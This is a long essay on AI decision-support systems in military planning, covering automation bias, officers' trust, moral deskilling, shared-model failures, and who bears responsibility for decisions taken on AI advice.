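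In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues offer two explanations for why trainees may have discounted the AI's labels. The researchers had told the trainees that the labels could be wrong, and people trust their own eyes after a lifetime of using them. Many trainees said they stopped believing the AI after its first mistake. They remained highly confident in their own decisions even when those decisions were wrong.

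A campaign planner cannot trust her own eyes in this way, because she cannot see the enemy reserve that the adviser has marked behind a town. She can only check other reports, which may have passed through the same software. She might therefore rely on the adviser where the trainees would have ignored it. The films were also morally simple once the viewer knew what the stranger was holding. They tested whether people would accept help with a fact, but not whether they would accept a machine's judgment about how many civilian deaths are acceptable in an attack on a bridge.

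### What officers say they trust

In October 2023, Lushenko surveyed senior officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges about AI in strategic decisions (*AI, trust, and the war room*, 2026). He used a conjoint experiment, in which the researcher varies several features of an imaginary system at once and measures which ones change people's answers. He varied nine features, according to *Trust but Verify*, his own account of the research, published by the Modern War Institute.

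The officers trusted AI more for non-lethal purposes, and when it was precise and remained under some human control. International oversight also increased their trust. They weighed harm to civilians and soldiers against mission success. *Trust but verify* (Lushenko, 2024) reports that service members generally doubted the merits of working with AI in a hypothetical war against a near-equal power.

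Lushenko thinks this contradicts claims that soldiers defer uncritically to machines. It does show that officers have conditions for trusting AI, several of them moral. But he measured attitudes, and an officer who says in a survey that she would insist on human control may still approve an AI's plan when tired. Lushenko himself notes that people sometimes trust a machine because they see others using it, and that commanders set the habits of their subordinates. An officer whose commander regularly praises the AI may approve its plans despite her private doubts.

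*Black Box Warfare* (2026) observed the decisions of 2,015 Israeli military personnel using a close replica of a real system that supports targeting. Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026) reports strong evidence of algorithm aversion in the two experiments, especially when the expected collateral damage was high. Explaining the recommendations reduced the aversion and led to more thoughtful evaluation. This is some evidence against moral buffering, which should make deference more attractive when many civilians might die.

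"Aversion" may be the wrong word for some refusals. A soldier who refuses a recommended strike because it would kill too many civilians may be right. She is averse to the algorithm only if she would have accepted the same recommendation from a human analyst, and even then, accepting it from the analyst might have been the mistake.

Early reports from Gaza described Israeli operators spending only seconds on each target the Lavender system proposed. Kahn and colleagues think these reports were probably wrong, and that Lavender's use reflected the level of confidence Israeli commanders had decided to accept. If so, the most important act of deference was the commanders' choice of that level, which an experiment on individual soldiers would miss.

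### Rejecting correct advice

In July 1988 the US cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected this in favour of their own judgement. Time pressure can make people accept advice without checking it, but here it probably made it harder for the crew to give up a belief they had already formed.

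Horowitz and Kahn describe the opposite error, trusting the machine too much. In 2003, failures in the Patriot missile system's automated tracking and identification contributed to two accidents that killed three people. Established practice had favoured the automatic settings. Neither this case nor the previous one shows which error is more common, but a rule of always trusting the machine, or always trusting the crew, would have killed people in one of them.

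The *Vincennes* case also bears on ethical autonomy. The crew decided for themselves whether to fire, but they believed the airliner was a warplane. If they had accepted the machine's identification of the aircraft, they would still have made the moral judgement themselves, and it would have been easy. A planner who insists on settling every fact herself can make worse moral decisions, because she may be judging a situation that does not exist.

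### When checking adds errors

Armies usually respond to worries about automation bias by requiring a person to review the AI's advice. Whether this reduces error depends on how many mistakes the reviewer catches and how often she rejects good advice. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that an AI system gets 90 out of 100 recommendations right, and that its reviewer catches half of the errors but wrongly rejects 10% of the good advice. She misses 5 of the 10 wrong recommendations and rejects 9 of the 90 right ones, which results in 14 errors, compared with 10 without review.

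If e is the adviser's error rate, c the share of errors that the reviewer catches and r the share of good advice that she wrongly rejects, then

error after review = e(1 − c) + (1 − e)r

Review lowers the error only if r is less than ec/(1 − e). In the example, this threshold is 0.05/0.90, or about 5.6%. The table shows the effect of changing the adviser while keeping the same reviewer.

| Adviser's accuracy | Error without review | Error with review | Wrong rejections must stay below |
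|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20% | 18% | 12.5% |
| 90% | 10% | 14% | 5.6% |
| 95% | 5% | 12% | 2.6% |
| 99% | 1% | 10.4% | 0.5% |

A reviewer who improves on a mediocre adviser's recommendations makes an excellent adviser's recommendations worse. This fits research that Lushenko cites, in which people and AI working together did worse than the better of the two working alone.

The calculation assumes that every recommendation is either right or wrong, and that rejecting wrong advice always leads to a right decision while rejecting right advice always leads to a wrong one. It also assumes that all errors are equally bad and that the reviewer catches the same share of errors however good the adviser is. These assumptions fit the *Vincennes* case quite well, because an aircraft either is a warplane or is not, and anyone who rejects the correct identification must be wrong.

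They suit planning much less well, because a commander who rejects a sound plan can ask for another, which may also be sound. Suppose that 80% of the staff's replacement plans are good. The reviewer rejects 14 of the 100 plans, 5 bad and 9 good, and about 3 of the replacements are bad. With the 5 bad plans that she missed, that makes about 8 errors, fewer than the 10 bad plans in the original 100. On these figures, review reduces errors as long as more than about 64% of the replacements are good, though the staff must spend time writing them.

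Some errors also do more harm than others. Suppose approving a bad plan does ten times as much harm as rejecting a good one. Ten bad plans approved without review would do 100 units of harm. If a reviewer stopped five of them but needlessly rejected nine good plans, the total would fall to 59, even though she made more errors than there were without review. She could prevent most of the harm if she caught the flaws that would kill people, but much less if she spotted a weak bridge and missed a hospital.

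The last assumption probably overstates how well review works, since there is evidence that people check less when automation is always accurate. If an adviser is right 99% of the time, its reviewer may get so little practice at finding faults that she catches far fewer than half of them. An army cannot tell whether review helps unless it measures how often its officers reject good advice, and this is what the West Point study measured least well.

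### Accuracy and the planner's own judgement

On the original assumptions, a commander who approves all hundred recommendations without reading them makes 10 errors, while the careful reviewer makes 14. But like the commander who approved the power cut unread, she has not judged any of the plans. She would also approve every recommendation from an adviser that was right 40% of the time.

The four extra errors still matter, however conscientious the second commander is, because they could be plans that fail and kill people. This is a strong reason for her to stop checking the things that the machine does reliably better than she does, such as adding up fuel. It does not carry over directly to moral decisions, because the example assumes that somebody already knows which recommendations were right. An aircraft-recognition test has known answers, but a ranking of plans can be marked right or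 wrong only after somebody has decided how much weight to give civilian deaths. An army that counted every departure from the machine's ranking as a mistake would therefore be adopting the machine's values as its standard.

Researchers could test more directly whether a planner's decision depends on her own moral reasons by showing officers the same recommendation twice, some weeks apart, and changing one morally important fact in the underlying reports, such as whether families are sheltering in the building. An officer who judges for herself should at least reconsider, while one who follows the machine will give the same answer both times. None of the studies with soldiers included this test.

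## What long use may do to officers, staffs and governments

An officer might pass such a test in her first week with an AI adviser and fail it five years later, because the adviser has been making the judgements that used to keep her in practice. This loss of skill in moral judgement is called moral deskilling. Shannon Vallor (2013), in *The Future of Military Virtue*, applied the idea to armed forces. She wrote mainly about weapons and cyber defences that act by themselves, but her argument also covers software that tells officers what to do. One of her examples is an algorithm from West Point that ranks the members of a terrorist network as targets and tends to place mid-level lieutenants above top commanders. She asks what moral skills officers would still need if they also relied on software to decide whether to kill or capture the person.

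### The argument from lost practice

Applied to AI advisers, Vallor's argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Good moral judgement is partly a skill.
2. People acquire and keep this skill only by practising it.
3. AI advisers take over the decisions on which officers would practise.
4. So officers who rely on AI advisers for long enough will lose the skill or never acquire it.

Vallor uses honesty as an example to explain the role of practice. A person becomes honest by telling the truth many times, at first with guidance from honest people, until she can judge whom to tell, when, and how much. This skill is only part of virtue, since someone may know what is right and still not do it, but good intentions are not enough without it. An officer who sincerely wants to spare civilians, but has never had to weigh an attack against their safety, may not know what to ask about a plan she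 is given.

Vallor argues that nobody is fit to override a decision unless she has practised making the same or similar decisions, learned from her mistakes, and been corrected by experts. This is a particular problem for armies that rely on a human to approve the machine's plans, because approving and vetoing plans exercises far fewer skills than making them. Today's colonels can check the software's plans against their own experience because they wrote plans as captains, but a captain who joins a staff in 2027 may never write one.

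Vallor also thinks the loss of officers' skill would be bad even if machines chose as well as officers do, just as it would be sad if nobody could make beautiful things by hand any more. A family living next to a target would probably accept less skilled officers if fewer bombs hit the wrong house, and Vallor agrees that fewer civilian deaths would have to be taken into account. The argument for preserving the skill is stronger where machines sometimes fail and officers' judgement is still needed.

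### Practical wisdom and the commander's eye

Ringquist and Thompson, who teach at the US Army's staff college, base a similar argument on Aristotle in *Artificial Intelligence and Data Biases* (2026). Aristotle's *phronesis*, or practical wisdom, is the capacity to deliberate well about what to do in particular circumstances. He distinguished it from *technē*, the skill of producing things by fixed rules. He thought that people become just by doing just acts. Ringquist and Thompson add that habits form even when no one intends them to, so an officer who defers to software every day is forming a habit of deferring. They also think an officer who routinely ignores tools that could improve her decisions lacks prudence.

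Aristotle wrote that people deliberate about means and not about ends. If he was right, a commander cannot protect her practical wisdom by deciding the mission's purpose herself and leaving the courses of action to an AI adviser, because the courses of action are the means. Ringquist and Thompson also use Aristotle's *akrasia*, or weakness of will. A commander may know that she ought to think a plan through and accept the quick answer anyway. More ethics teaching would not help her much, since she already knows what she should do.

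The Prussian theorist Carl von Clausewitz used the term *coup d'œil* for a commander's trained ability to see quickly what matters in a confused situation. He thought this ability was partly a talent, but one developed by education, experience and repeated use. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026), in *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement*, argue that AI changes the conditions in which commanders develop it, because accepting the software's answer becomes a habit. They cite research in which people accepted wrong automated recommendations 60 to 80% of the time. The West Point cadets did so about 8% of the time, so whether the habit forms probably depends on the task and the user.

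The Clausewitzian version is mostly about military judgement. A commander who is superb at recognising the decisive moment could use that skill to massacre a garrison. The skill still matters morally, because a commander who misreads the battle cannot tell how much harm is necessary to win it. It is also easier to train than practical wisdom, because commanders often learn from a battle that they misread the ground, but seldom learn that they gave too little weight to the people living there.

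### Testing the premises

Only part of moral judgement is a skill that fades without practice. An officer whose software marks hospitals on her map will not forget that hospitals matter. She could more easily lose the ability to judge whether six hours without power is too long for a particular hospital, or to notice that a school bus mentioned in a report implies a school.

Practice builds a skill only if it comes with correction, and many planners never find out how their plans affected people. Years of such practice may have made them more confident but no wiser. Vallor admits that armies can also discourage moral reasoning without AI, by giving officers legal templates and decision trees to follow. The argument that AI advisers erode moral skill therefore overstates how much practice officers in such an army would lose.

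Vallor doubts that wargames and simulators can replace real decisions, because they may lack the necessary "situational richness and moral gravity". But most officers in a peacetime army have never planned a real attack. If only real decisions teach moral judgement, those officers already lack it for reasons other than AI. If exercises teach it too, an army can preserve the skill by having officers regularly plan exercises without AI. This seems to me the best objection to the argument, though it depends on armies holding such exercises even when their AI software makes them seem a waste of time.

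Whether AI advisers take away officers' practice at making decisions depends on how officers use them. The trainee officers in Canberra made their own decisions regardless of the AI's labels, and people who ignore an adviser lose no practice. Dobos and colleagues take the danger of moral deskilling seriously and add that veterans would carry the loss into civilian life. But their experiment recorded twelve separate decisions by each trainee, so it could not detect a change over years.

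Nobody appears to have published a study that measured officers' moral judgement before and after months of work with an AI adviser. Ringquist and Thompson discuss the Israeli military's use of AI in Gaza but decline to judge whether its leaders lost moral skill. Wood and A. P. Rebera (2025), by contrast, cite the moral performance of drone pilots in Ukraine as proof that soldierly virtues still guide decisions in war. Those pilots work at a distance and through machines, but if they still choose what to hit, they are getting practice in moral judgement that an officer with an AI adviser might lose.

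### Endoscopists after three months with AI

The best-known measurement of skill after exposure to AI comes from medicine. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that in late 2021 began using software to spot bowel polyps on some days but not others. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the software was introduced with those done without it in the three months after.

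The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had been in practice for almost 28 years on average. Before the software was introduced, they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4% of patients (226 of 795). Afterwards, when they worked without AI, the rate was 22.4% (145 of 648). The drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) is about a fifth of the original rate. Adjusting for the patients' age and sex hardly changed the result.

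The study does not prove that AI caused the drop. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. Examinations rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, counting those with AI, so the doctors may simply have been more rushed. The researchers could not check this because they had no record of how long each doctor spent withdrawing the instrument, which is when doctors do most of their looking. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination did not change.

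Even if AI was the cause, the doctors may not have lost any skill. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the doctors became less motivated, less focused and less responsible when they worked without it. The researchers cite an experiment in which doctors moved their eyes less while using such software, and another in which doctors reading mammograms found less when they expected AI support. Three months is a short time to forget something practised for 28 years, so a lapse of attention seems more likely to me than a loss of skill, and it would be easier to reverse.

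The decline in doctors' own skill may not matter if the software stays on and does better than they ever did. One expert quoted by the Science Media Centre (2025) imagined someone making this argument by asking "who cares if more cancer is identified". But in the Polish centres the detection rate with AI was 25.3%, lower than the doctors' own rate before they had it, though after adjustment this difference could be due to chance. The argument is weaker still in war because, unlike in colonoscopy, an enemy will try to jam the network or corrupt the data.

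The results also suggest a flaw in how armies may test AI advisers in future. Budzyń and colleagues point out that a trial can exaggerate the benefit of AI if doctors who use it every day perform worse when it is switched off. A trial that compared officers with and without their usual software would have the same flaw. The crews in the Air Force's 2025 trials were new to the tools, so this probably did not distort the results, but it could distort similar trials by 2030.

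The study is most relevant to whether planners notice what is at risk. A planner whose AI adviser nearly always marks hospitals could stop looking for them, as the doctors may have stopped looking carefully for polyps. The study is much weaker evidence about how planners decide how much risk to patients an attack justifies. A missed polyp is a factual mistake that a colleague can demonstrate, but a poor decision about acceptable risk is harder to prove wrong. The doctors also used their software many times a week, whereas a staff may go months without a decision that puts a hospital at risk.

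### Advisers that train judgement

An AI adviser could also improve moral judgement. Vallor herself suggests systems that tell soldiers more about the morally important features of the battlefield, or that give them feedback on whether their pattern of decisions meets the standards of honour and restraint expected of them. Feedback is the more promising idea because officers get so little of it now. A system that reviewed two years of a planner's exercises might show her that she accepts twice as much risk to civilians late at night as in the morning. Someone would still have to decide how much risk was too much, and if that decision were left to the software, the feedback would train officers in the software's values.

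AI advisers might also free time for moral thought, but a planner gets practice only if she uses that time to weigh something herself. A practical arrangement would be for the software to calculate fuel every time and for the planner to write her own estimate of the harm to civilians before she sees the machine's. She would do the part worth practising, then learn where she had gone wrong by comparing the two estimates.

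This is all consistent with Vallor's view that deskilling is an empirical question that depends on how people use the technology. Her argument shows that an army should expect its officers' judgement to get worse if it gives them finished plans for years and never has them plan unaided. It leaves open how quickly this would happen and whether the army could easily prevent it.

### What a headquarters loses

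In *Tools of war and virtue*, Hovd (2023) argues against Vallor that technology is more likely to cause ethical deskilling by changing what institutions can do than by preventing individuals from developing the right traits. A headquarters can indeed get worse at moral judgement even if none of its officers do.

*Integrators at war* (Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht, 2026) lists work that AI could take over in decisions on the resort to force, and the list also fits a military headquarters. Junior staff now pick out enemy vehicles in images, trained analysts look for patterns in movements and communications, and senior analysts turn these into scenarios and recommendations. AI could do some of the work at each level. If it takes over all three levels, the people who used to pass their work upwards will no longer be there to disagree with one another.

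Suppose a lieutenant has spent a week studying photographs of one town and knows that the building with trucks outside is a bakery. She tells the captain, who was about to list it as a supply depot. Software might also have recognised the bakery, but if it had not, a smaller headquarters would have nobody who had studied the town that closely. The lieutenant might also object to the whole attack. Her objection would carry little authority, but a commander who heard it would have to answer it.

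Checking also loses value if the people who check use the same software. Suppose a captain overlooks one protected building in five, and so does the major who reviews his work. If their oversights are independent, both will miss a given building only 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2). If both take their list of buildings from one AI adviser that omits one in five, and neither looks beyond it, they will both miss the same 20%. The plan will still have two signatures, but the major will find none of the buildings the captain missed.

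The loss that takes longest to appear would be in training. Senior planners learn to judge estimates by writing bad ones as juniors and having someone criticize them in detail. If an army removes those junior posts, its experienced officers will keep working for years, and the results may look excellent. The shortage will appear perhaps fifteen years later, when the captains it didn't train would have become colonels. The army can't then hire replacements from outside, because no other employer trains them.

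### The case for smaller staffs

The article in War on the Rocks nevertheless makes a good case for cutting staffs. A large headquarters needs more equipment and gives off more radio signals, so drones and long-range missiles can find it more easily. The Army is already using lessons from Ukraine to redesign its command posts so that they can disperse and move. Smaller staffs have moral as well as military benefits, because a smaller headquarters is more likely to survive and keep controlling its units, and fewer people are at risk if the enemy hits it.

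Large staffs also hinder their own work. Each new specialty, such as cyber or space, has to coordinate with all the others. Six sections make 15 pairs that may need to agree, while twelve make 66. The Army found that commanders often leave briefings without the knowledge they need because their staffs give them raw data instead of conclusions. Assembling slides all day teaches a lieutenant little about right and wrong, so her moral development is no reason to keep her doing it.

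War on the Rocks recommends making the deepest cuts among people who produce information and the smallest among those with the expertise to challenge it, and testing the idea at one headquarters first. It acknowledges that a small staff may not cope with a broken network or the loss of a section chief, and that officers who lose the habit of planning without machines may be unable to plan when the data becomes unreliable.

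The weakness of the War on the Rocks proposal is that officers who can challenge information usually learned how by producing it. It would begin by automating the running estimates that each section keeps, which is sensible if the aim is to save time but bad if the army also wants to train planners. The army could instead automate the slides first and keep junior officers writing estimates, using the software's version as a check. The staff would then shrink less, so the pilot headquarters should measure both how fast the staff works and how well its junior officers plan unaided after a year.

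### Many staffs with one model

Shared software can also make separate headquarters fail together, a risk Brittain-Hale and Soldaat call algorithmic monoculture. They argue that when commanders use the same AI systems, armies lose the variety of thinking that helps them recognise novelty, deception and surprise.

Suppose ten headquarters examine the same enemy decoys, and each has a 10% chance of believing them. On average, one will be fooled. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten will be fooled is one in ten billion, so at least one will almost certainly see through the decoys and be able to warn the others. If all ten instead accept the verdict of a single model with the same 10% chance of error, the average is still one, but there is a 10% chance that all ten will be fooled and none will be able to warn the others.

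If a model gives too little weight to civilian deaths, every staff that follows it will repeat that mistake, and the mistake will look normal because the plans all share it. An enemy also gains more by studying a model that everyone uses.

Real cases would fall between these extremes. Officers who went to the same schools and read the same doctrine also make similar mistakes, as US Army officers did in Iraq in 2003. Staffs that share a model will give it different reports and ask it different questions, so their answers will sometimes differ. A shared model is also easier to correct, because one correction reaches everyone, whereas ten headquarters would each have to be taught separately to look for generators. An army could keep much of this benefit by having one headquarters in ten use a different model, or none, and comparing the results.

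### Cabinets and parliaments

Toni Erskine of the Australian National University and Steven Miller of Harvard lead a project on the effects on governments, funded by Australia's defence department. In *Computer says, “war”*, Erskine and Miller (2026) introduce thirteen articles on AI and the decision to resort to force. They expect AI to influence this decision through automated defences that could start a war by themselves and through systems that advise leaders.

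Erskine and Miller call a more direct role for AI "imminent and inevitable", but concede that their proposal is speculative. Intelligence agencies already use AI in analysis, contractors have reportedly tested systems that predict enemy attacks, and the Pentagon says the president is among the users of its Maven system. This evidence supports "imminent" much better than "inevitable".

Their project organises the dangers into what it calls four complications:

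1. AI displaces human judgement, which can cause unintended escalation and weaken deterrence.
2. People defer to machines, lose their own skills and may trust the machines too much or for bad reasons.
3. Opaque systems make it hard for a state to explain and justify a decision to go to war.
4. AI changes the organisations that make the decision and can aggravate their existing faults.

The danger of escalation arises because governments try to infer one another's intentions. A government might move troops to the border as a bluff and expect the ministers on the other side to recognise it. If those ministers rely on software that treats any troop movement there as preparation for an attack, the bluff may start the war it was meant to avoid. Ministers have misread bluffs without software too, but they could at least ask themselves what they would have meant by such a move.

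The contributors disagree about how AI advisers affect skill. As Erskine and Miller summarise him, Renic argues that AI advisers prevent leaders from developing moral and political wisdom and a "tragic sensibility", and so from asking the right questions about war. A leader with this sensibility would presumably ask what the war will do to people even if it succeeds. Vold is more hopeful and thinks advisers could help commanders by narrowing the options, helping them picture the situation and making up for tiredness. Both could be right about different uses, but an adviser that narrows the options can also settle a moral question before anyone sees it.

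The argument from lost practice applies less directly to ministers than to officers. Few ministers ever decide whether to go to war, and hardly any do it often enough to become skilled. They depend on diplomats and intelligence analysts who interpret foreign governments every day, and AI could take away that practice. Ministers and the developers of their AI advisers would also learn little from experience, because they could not tell afterwards whether a war had been needless. Müller and colleagues point out that a code has visibly failed if the enemy reads the message and acts on it, but that nobody can know what would have happened if a state had not struck first.

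Suppose software estimates for a cabinet that there is a 70% chance that a neighbour will attack within ten days. In the past, the foreign minister might have reported the ambassador's view that the neighbour had deployed its troops to impress voters, the defence minister might have offered a more alarming view, and each would have had to persuade the others. With a single figure in front of them, the ministers can easily all discuss how to respond without ever discussing how likely an attack is.

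Parliament and the public then have less to examine. Erskine and Miller note that states are expected to justify their wars, and that a British inquiry later reassessed the country's reasons for invading Iraq in 2003. Logan points out that deliberation in democracies normally produces documents, such as records of meetings, that people can later use to hold leaders to account. If AI replaces part of that process, an inquiry may find a forecast instead of an argument. A log of ministers' questions and the system's answers might be more complete than the minutes of a meeting, but it would not show why ministers believed those answers.

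Erskine and Davis predict that a state which embeds AI advisers throughout its decision-making will learn less as an institution, respond less to criticism from abroad and become less likely to respect international limits on going to war. This prediction is untested, and governments without AI have often ignored such criticism. Heng thinks AI could worsen organisations' existing faults, and wants governments to train decision-makers and to question groupthink, the tendency of a close group to agree too readily. Hammond-Errey warns that the American companies which supply the systems could undermine the autonomy of states that depend on them. The Pentagon's removal of Claude suggests that a powerful state can drop one supplier, but smaller states may find this harder.

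Rivalries within large governments may partly protect them from shared-model error. The United States has 18 intelligence organisations, several of which are reluctant to cooperate, and Erskine and Miller expect them to build or buy separate AI systems. A president deciding whether to use nuclear weapons could then receive conflicting machine assessments. Erskine and Miller see this as a further difficulty for her, which it would be with only minutes to decide. But she would also learn from the conflict that at least one of the machines is wrong, unless her staff merged the assessments into a single recommendation before she saw them.

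## Who is responsible for a decision taken on AI advice

Suppose the president accepts a merged recommendation of this kind, orders an attack, and later learns that the threat did not exist. When people ask who was responsible, they may be asking who caused the mistake, who has to answer for it, who deserves blame, or who is legally liable.

The question of who is responsible can have different answers even in a small case. Suppose an AI adviser recommends cutting a district's power for six hours, and the commander approves. The hospital's generators run for only four hours, but a clerk had entered eight in the database. Patients start to die in the fifth hour.

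The clerk, the commander and the aircrew all helped to cause the deaths, though the aircrew may have done nothing wrong. The commander has decision responsibility, which is the moral and legal duty of a person or body to answer for a decision and its foreseeable results, including the deaths in this case. She owes an explanation even if nobody blames her.

Devitt (2022), drawing on the legal philosopher Joel Feinberg, holds that a person deserves blame only if she contributed significantly to the harm and was at fault. She is reckless if she could foresee the harm and did nothing, and negligent if she never considered a probable harm. To deserve blame, she must also have known the situation, been able to act, and been free to decide. Ignorance excuses her unless she kept herself ignorant. For example, a commander is not to blame if she asked how long the generators would last and got the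 wrong figure from a database she had good reason to trust, but she was negligent if she never asked.

A state, as well as a person, can be legally liable. A government that has violated the laws of war must compensate the victims, investigate, and prosecute where appropriate, as Human Rights Watch (2026) points out. If the power cut was unlawful, the state could owe the patients' families compensation even though no court could convict any one officer.

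### The responsibility gap

A responsibility gap is a harm for which, some philosophers argue, nobody can fairly hold any human responsible, because a machine shaped the outcome. The idea comes from Andreas Matthias, who wrote about learning machines in 2004, and Robert Sparrow, who applied it to autonomous weapons in 2007. The argument usually runs like this:

1. A person is responsible for a harm only if she could foresee and control what led to it.
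2. Nobody can fully foresee or control what a learning machine will do, because its behaviour comes from its training and surroundings and not from rules that somebody wrote.
3. The machine cannot be responsible either, because nobody can meaningfully blame or punish it.
4. So for some of the harms that learning machines cause, nobody is responsible.

Sparrow argues that a war is fought justly only if someone can answer for the deaths in it, and concludes that armies should not use autonomous weapons.

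The argument looks much weaker when a human approves the plan. The commander controls whether the plan goes ahead, because nothing happens until she agrees. She needs to foresee what the plan will do, as she would if a captain had written it, but she doesn't need to foresee what the adviser will recommend, because she can read the recommendation before she decides.

Approving a decision does not always make a person responsible for it. In *AlphaGo's Move 37 and Its Implications for AI‑Supported Military Decision‑Making*, Simpson imagines a ship's gun that must shoot down 1,000 incoming drones within five seconds, while an operator holds down a button to authorise the shots. She formally approves every shot, but five thousandths of a second is too little time to judge each one. Simpson thinks it would be exploitative to put her there so that the navy could hold her liable and avoid responsibility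 itself. A commander with four minutes to approve a 400-page plan is in a similar position.

Somebody must still answer for what the gun does, such as whoever designed the operator's post or ordered the gun's use. Simpson holds that some person or organisation is always responsible for such a system's mistakes, though nobody may deserve blame. This distinction greatly weakens the argument. Blameless disasters also happen without machines, for example when a staff has excellent reasons to believe a building is empty but is wrong. It would be much worse if nobody had to answer for the deaths, but learning software does not cause that by itself. Filler argues that any accountability gap results from an institution's deliberate or negligent choice.

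### Advice the commander would not have thought of

The most difficult problem for commanders in Simpson's account is "unpredictable brilliance", which Simpson expects AI advisers in headquarters to have. The example is AlphaGo's famous move 37 in the board game Go. AlphaGo calculated that a human would have made the move only one time in 10,000. Fan Hui, the European champion, who was judging the match, at first thought the move was bad, but later said that it had made all the earlier stones work together.

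He describes an adviser that recommends sending tanks into a town. Officers would normally send infantry, because enemy soldiers can easily ambush tanks in narrow streets. The adviser may have calculated that few enemy infantry are left in the town and that tanks can reach the bridge on the far side before the enemy finishes fortifying it. But the commander may be unable to see these calculations. The advice is valuable because her experience would not have led her to it, but that also gives her a reason to reject it.

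The plan also shifts danger from the infantry to the tank crews, who may never learn that software suggested the change.

Surprising advice can be easy to check. A safe route through a minefield may take a week to find but only an hour to verify. Fan Hui came to understand AlphaGo's move 37 after seeing it played. The commander is in real difficulty only if the reasons stay hidden or she has no time to examine them. If the adviser can show her that its plan depends on a town being empty, she can send a drone to look.

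Where the reasons stay hidden, she has to go by the adviser's record. Simpson accepts that training with the adviser would help, but points out that exercises do not include the real enemy, who will also adapt. The overall record can also mislead. Suppose, to use invented figures, that the adviser has made 1,000 recommendations and 900 were good. Of the 950 ordinary recommendations, 874 (92%) were good. The other 50 surprised the staff, and only 26 of them (52%) were good. The adviser's 90% record is accurate, but it is almost no help in judging the plan for the tanks. Even the 52% is uncertain, because with only 50 cases the true rate could easily be from about 38% to 66%.

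### Following the advice and refusing it

Suppose the commander follows the advice, enemy teams hidden in cellars destroy nine tanks, and 27 soldiers die. Simpson thinks the commander is free of blame as long as she used the adviser as instructed. The people who bought and approved it were responsible for checking its reliability, so he places any blame mainly on them. He applies this to ordinary recommendations as well as surprising ones, and accepts that commanders would also lose the praise when a plan succeeds. He writes that once a commander has confirmed that the adviser suits the situation, she has little left to do except accept what it recommends.

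This excuses her too easily. She could have asked whether the army had ever tested the adviser in towns, how old the reports about enemy infantry were, and whether the first tanks could turn back. She didn't need to understand why the plan was brilliant to ask these questions, and if she asked none of them, she was negligent.

She can also usually see who will get hurt, even if she cannot see why the plan should win. If the quickest way to the bridge runs through a crowded market, the harm is easy to foresee. The officials who approved the AI adviser two years earlier could not have known the market would be open that morning, so they can take responsibility for the adviser's general reliability but not for whether this attack is worth the harm. If she asked the right questions, weighed the danger to the market and still lost the tanks, she must answer for the decision, but it would be unfair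 to blame her.

Suppose the commander refuses the advice and sends the infantry. They take two days, the enemy fortifies the bridge, and 60 soldiers die. She can say in her defense that she followed accepted military practice. But Simpson argues that she has a duty to adopt an adviser's plan if her army knows it would achieve the objective with less risk to soldiers and civilians. A commander who insists on an explanation is risking other people's lives, unlike a patient, who may choose a worse treatment because she wants to understand it, since the risk is her own.

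She would deserve blame for refusing the adviser's plan only if the army knew the adviser was reliable for this kind of decision, and the same condition applies to banning an adviser outright. On the figures above, the surprising plans have no record of reliability. She would not deserve blame just because the plan would have won, since she has to be judged on what she could have known beforehand.

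An inquiry will find it hard to stick to this standard. Nobody can rerun the battle with tanks to prove that refusing the advice caused 60 deaths. But the dead soldiers' families will learn that the software offered another plan and the officer turned it down. If she had followed the advice and lost, she could have told them that she used an approved system. An officer who cares most about her career may therefore follow the advice, unless her army is just as hard on officers who accept bad advice without questioning it.

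### Command responsibility and audit trails

Filler thinks AI does not change who is responsible for a decision. Under US Navy regulations, a captain is responsible for her ship even while she is asleep, and if her crew negligently cause a collision, she loses her command. He says the navy removes captains for failing to build an organisation that acts responsibly without constant supervision, not for every failure. In his view, a commander who trusts an algorithm without questioning it is no different from one who orders an attack based on an unverified report.

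The rule rightly prevents a commander from blaming her AI adviser when something goes wrong. But it is easier to justify for a captain, who trains her watch officers and can keep a careless one off the bridge. A commander usually receives her AI adviser from headquarters and may be unable to retrain or replace it. The official who chose the software may be the person most like the captain. Filler allows for this by saying that the chain of command remains culpable if it authorises a system that nobody can reliably understand. For that reason, he would sometimes prefer a simpler and more predictable system.

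Filler also responds to the worry that AI makes decisions too obscure for anyone to answer for. He argues that human decisions under stress have always been obscure, because they depend on memory and fear, but software can keep an audit trail of the information it used and the options it rejected. He distinguishes this traceability from accountability, which means that a human has to answer for what happened. The audit trail does not excuse the commander, but an inquiry can use it as evidence to hold her to account.

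An audit trail would help in the hospital case. It would show the wrong figure for the generators, when the clerk entered it, and whether the commander opened the page containing it, but not whether she understood what she read.

A record can also be unfair if it covers only one side of the decision. Devitt examined Palantir's video demonstration of a military platform built on language models. Palantir promises a secure record of what operators and the AI do, but its public material does not explain how operators can check what the model tells them. If they cannot check it, the record will mostly provide evidence against them.

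### Blame on the nearest human

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a failure they only partly controlled. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the passengers. In Elish's comparison, a human operator absorbs the blame and so protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

Devitt's main example is the Uber test car that killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Arizona. The software kept reclassifying her and warned the operator only a fifth of a second before the impact. Uber had made the safety settings less sensitive, and a year earlier it had cut the number of people in each car from two to one. The operator was on her phone, and Devitt reports that the law held her solely liable. She was certainly at fault, because she could have seen Herzberg if she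 had been watching the road. But Uber could have foreseen that an operator's attention would lapse. Researchers have known that people cannot monitor a reliable machine for hours without losing attention since the Second World War, when British radar operators missed more signals the longer they watched.

The military example is the American attack on a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, which killed 42 people. The US military punished 12 of the 16 personnel involved. The charity asked who in the chain of command was ultimately responsible and never got an answer. Devitt treats this as a case of people lower down taking the blame for a failure of the whole system. The example fits less well because one of those punished was a general, so the blame did not fall only on the people nearest the attack.

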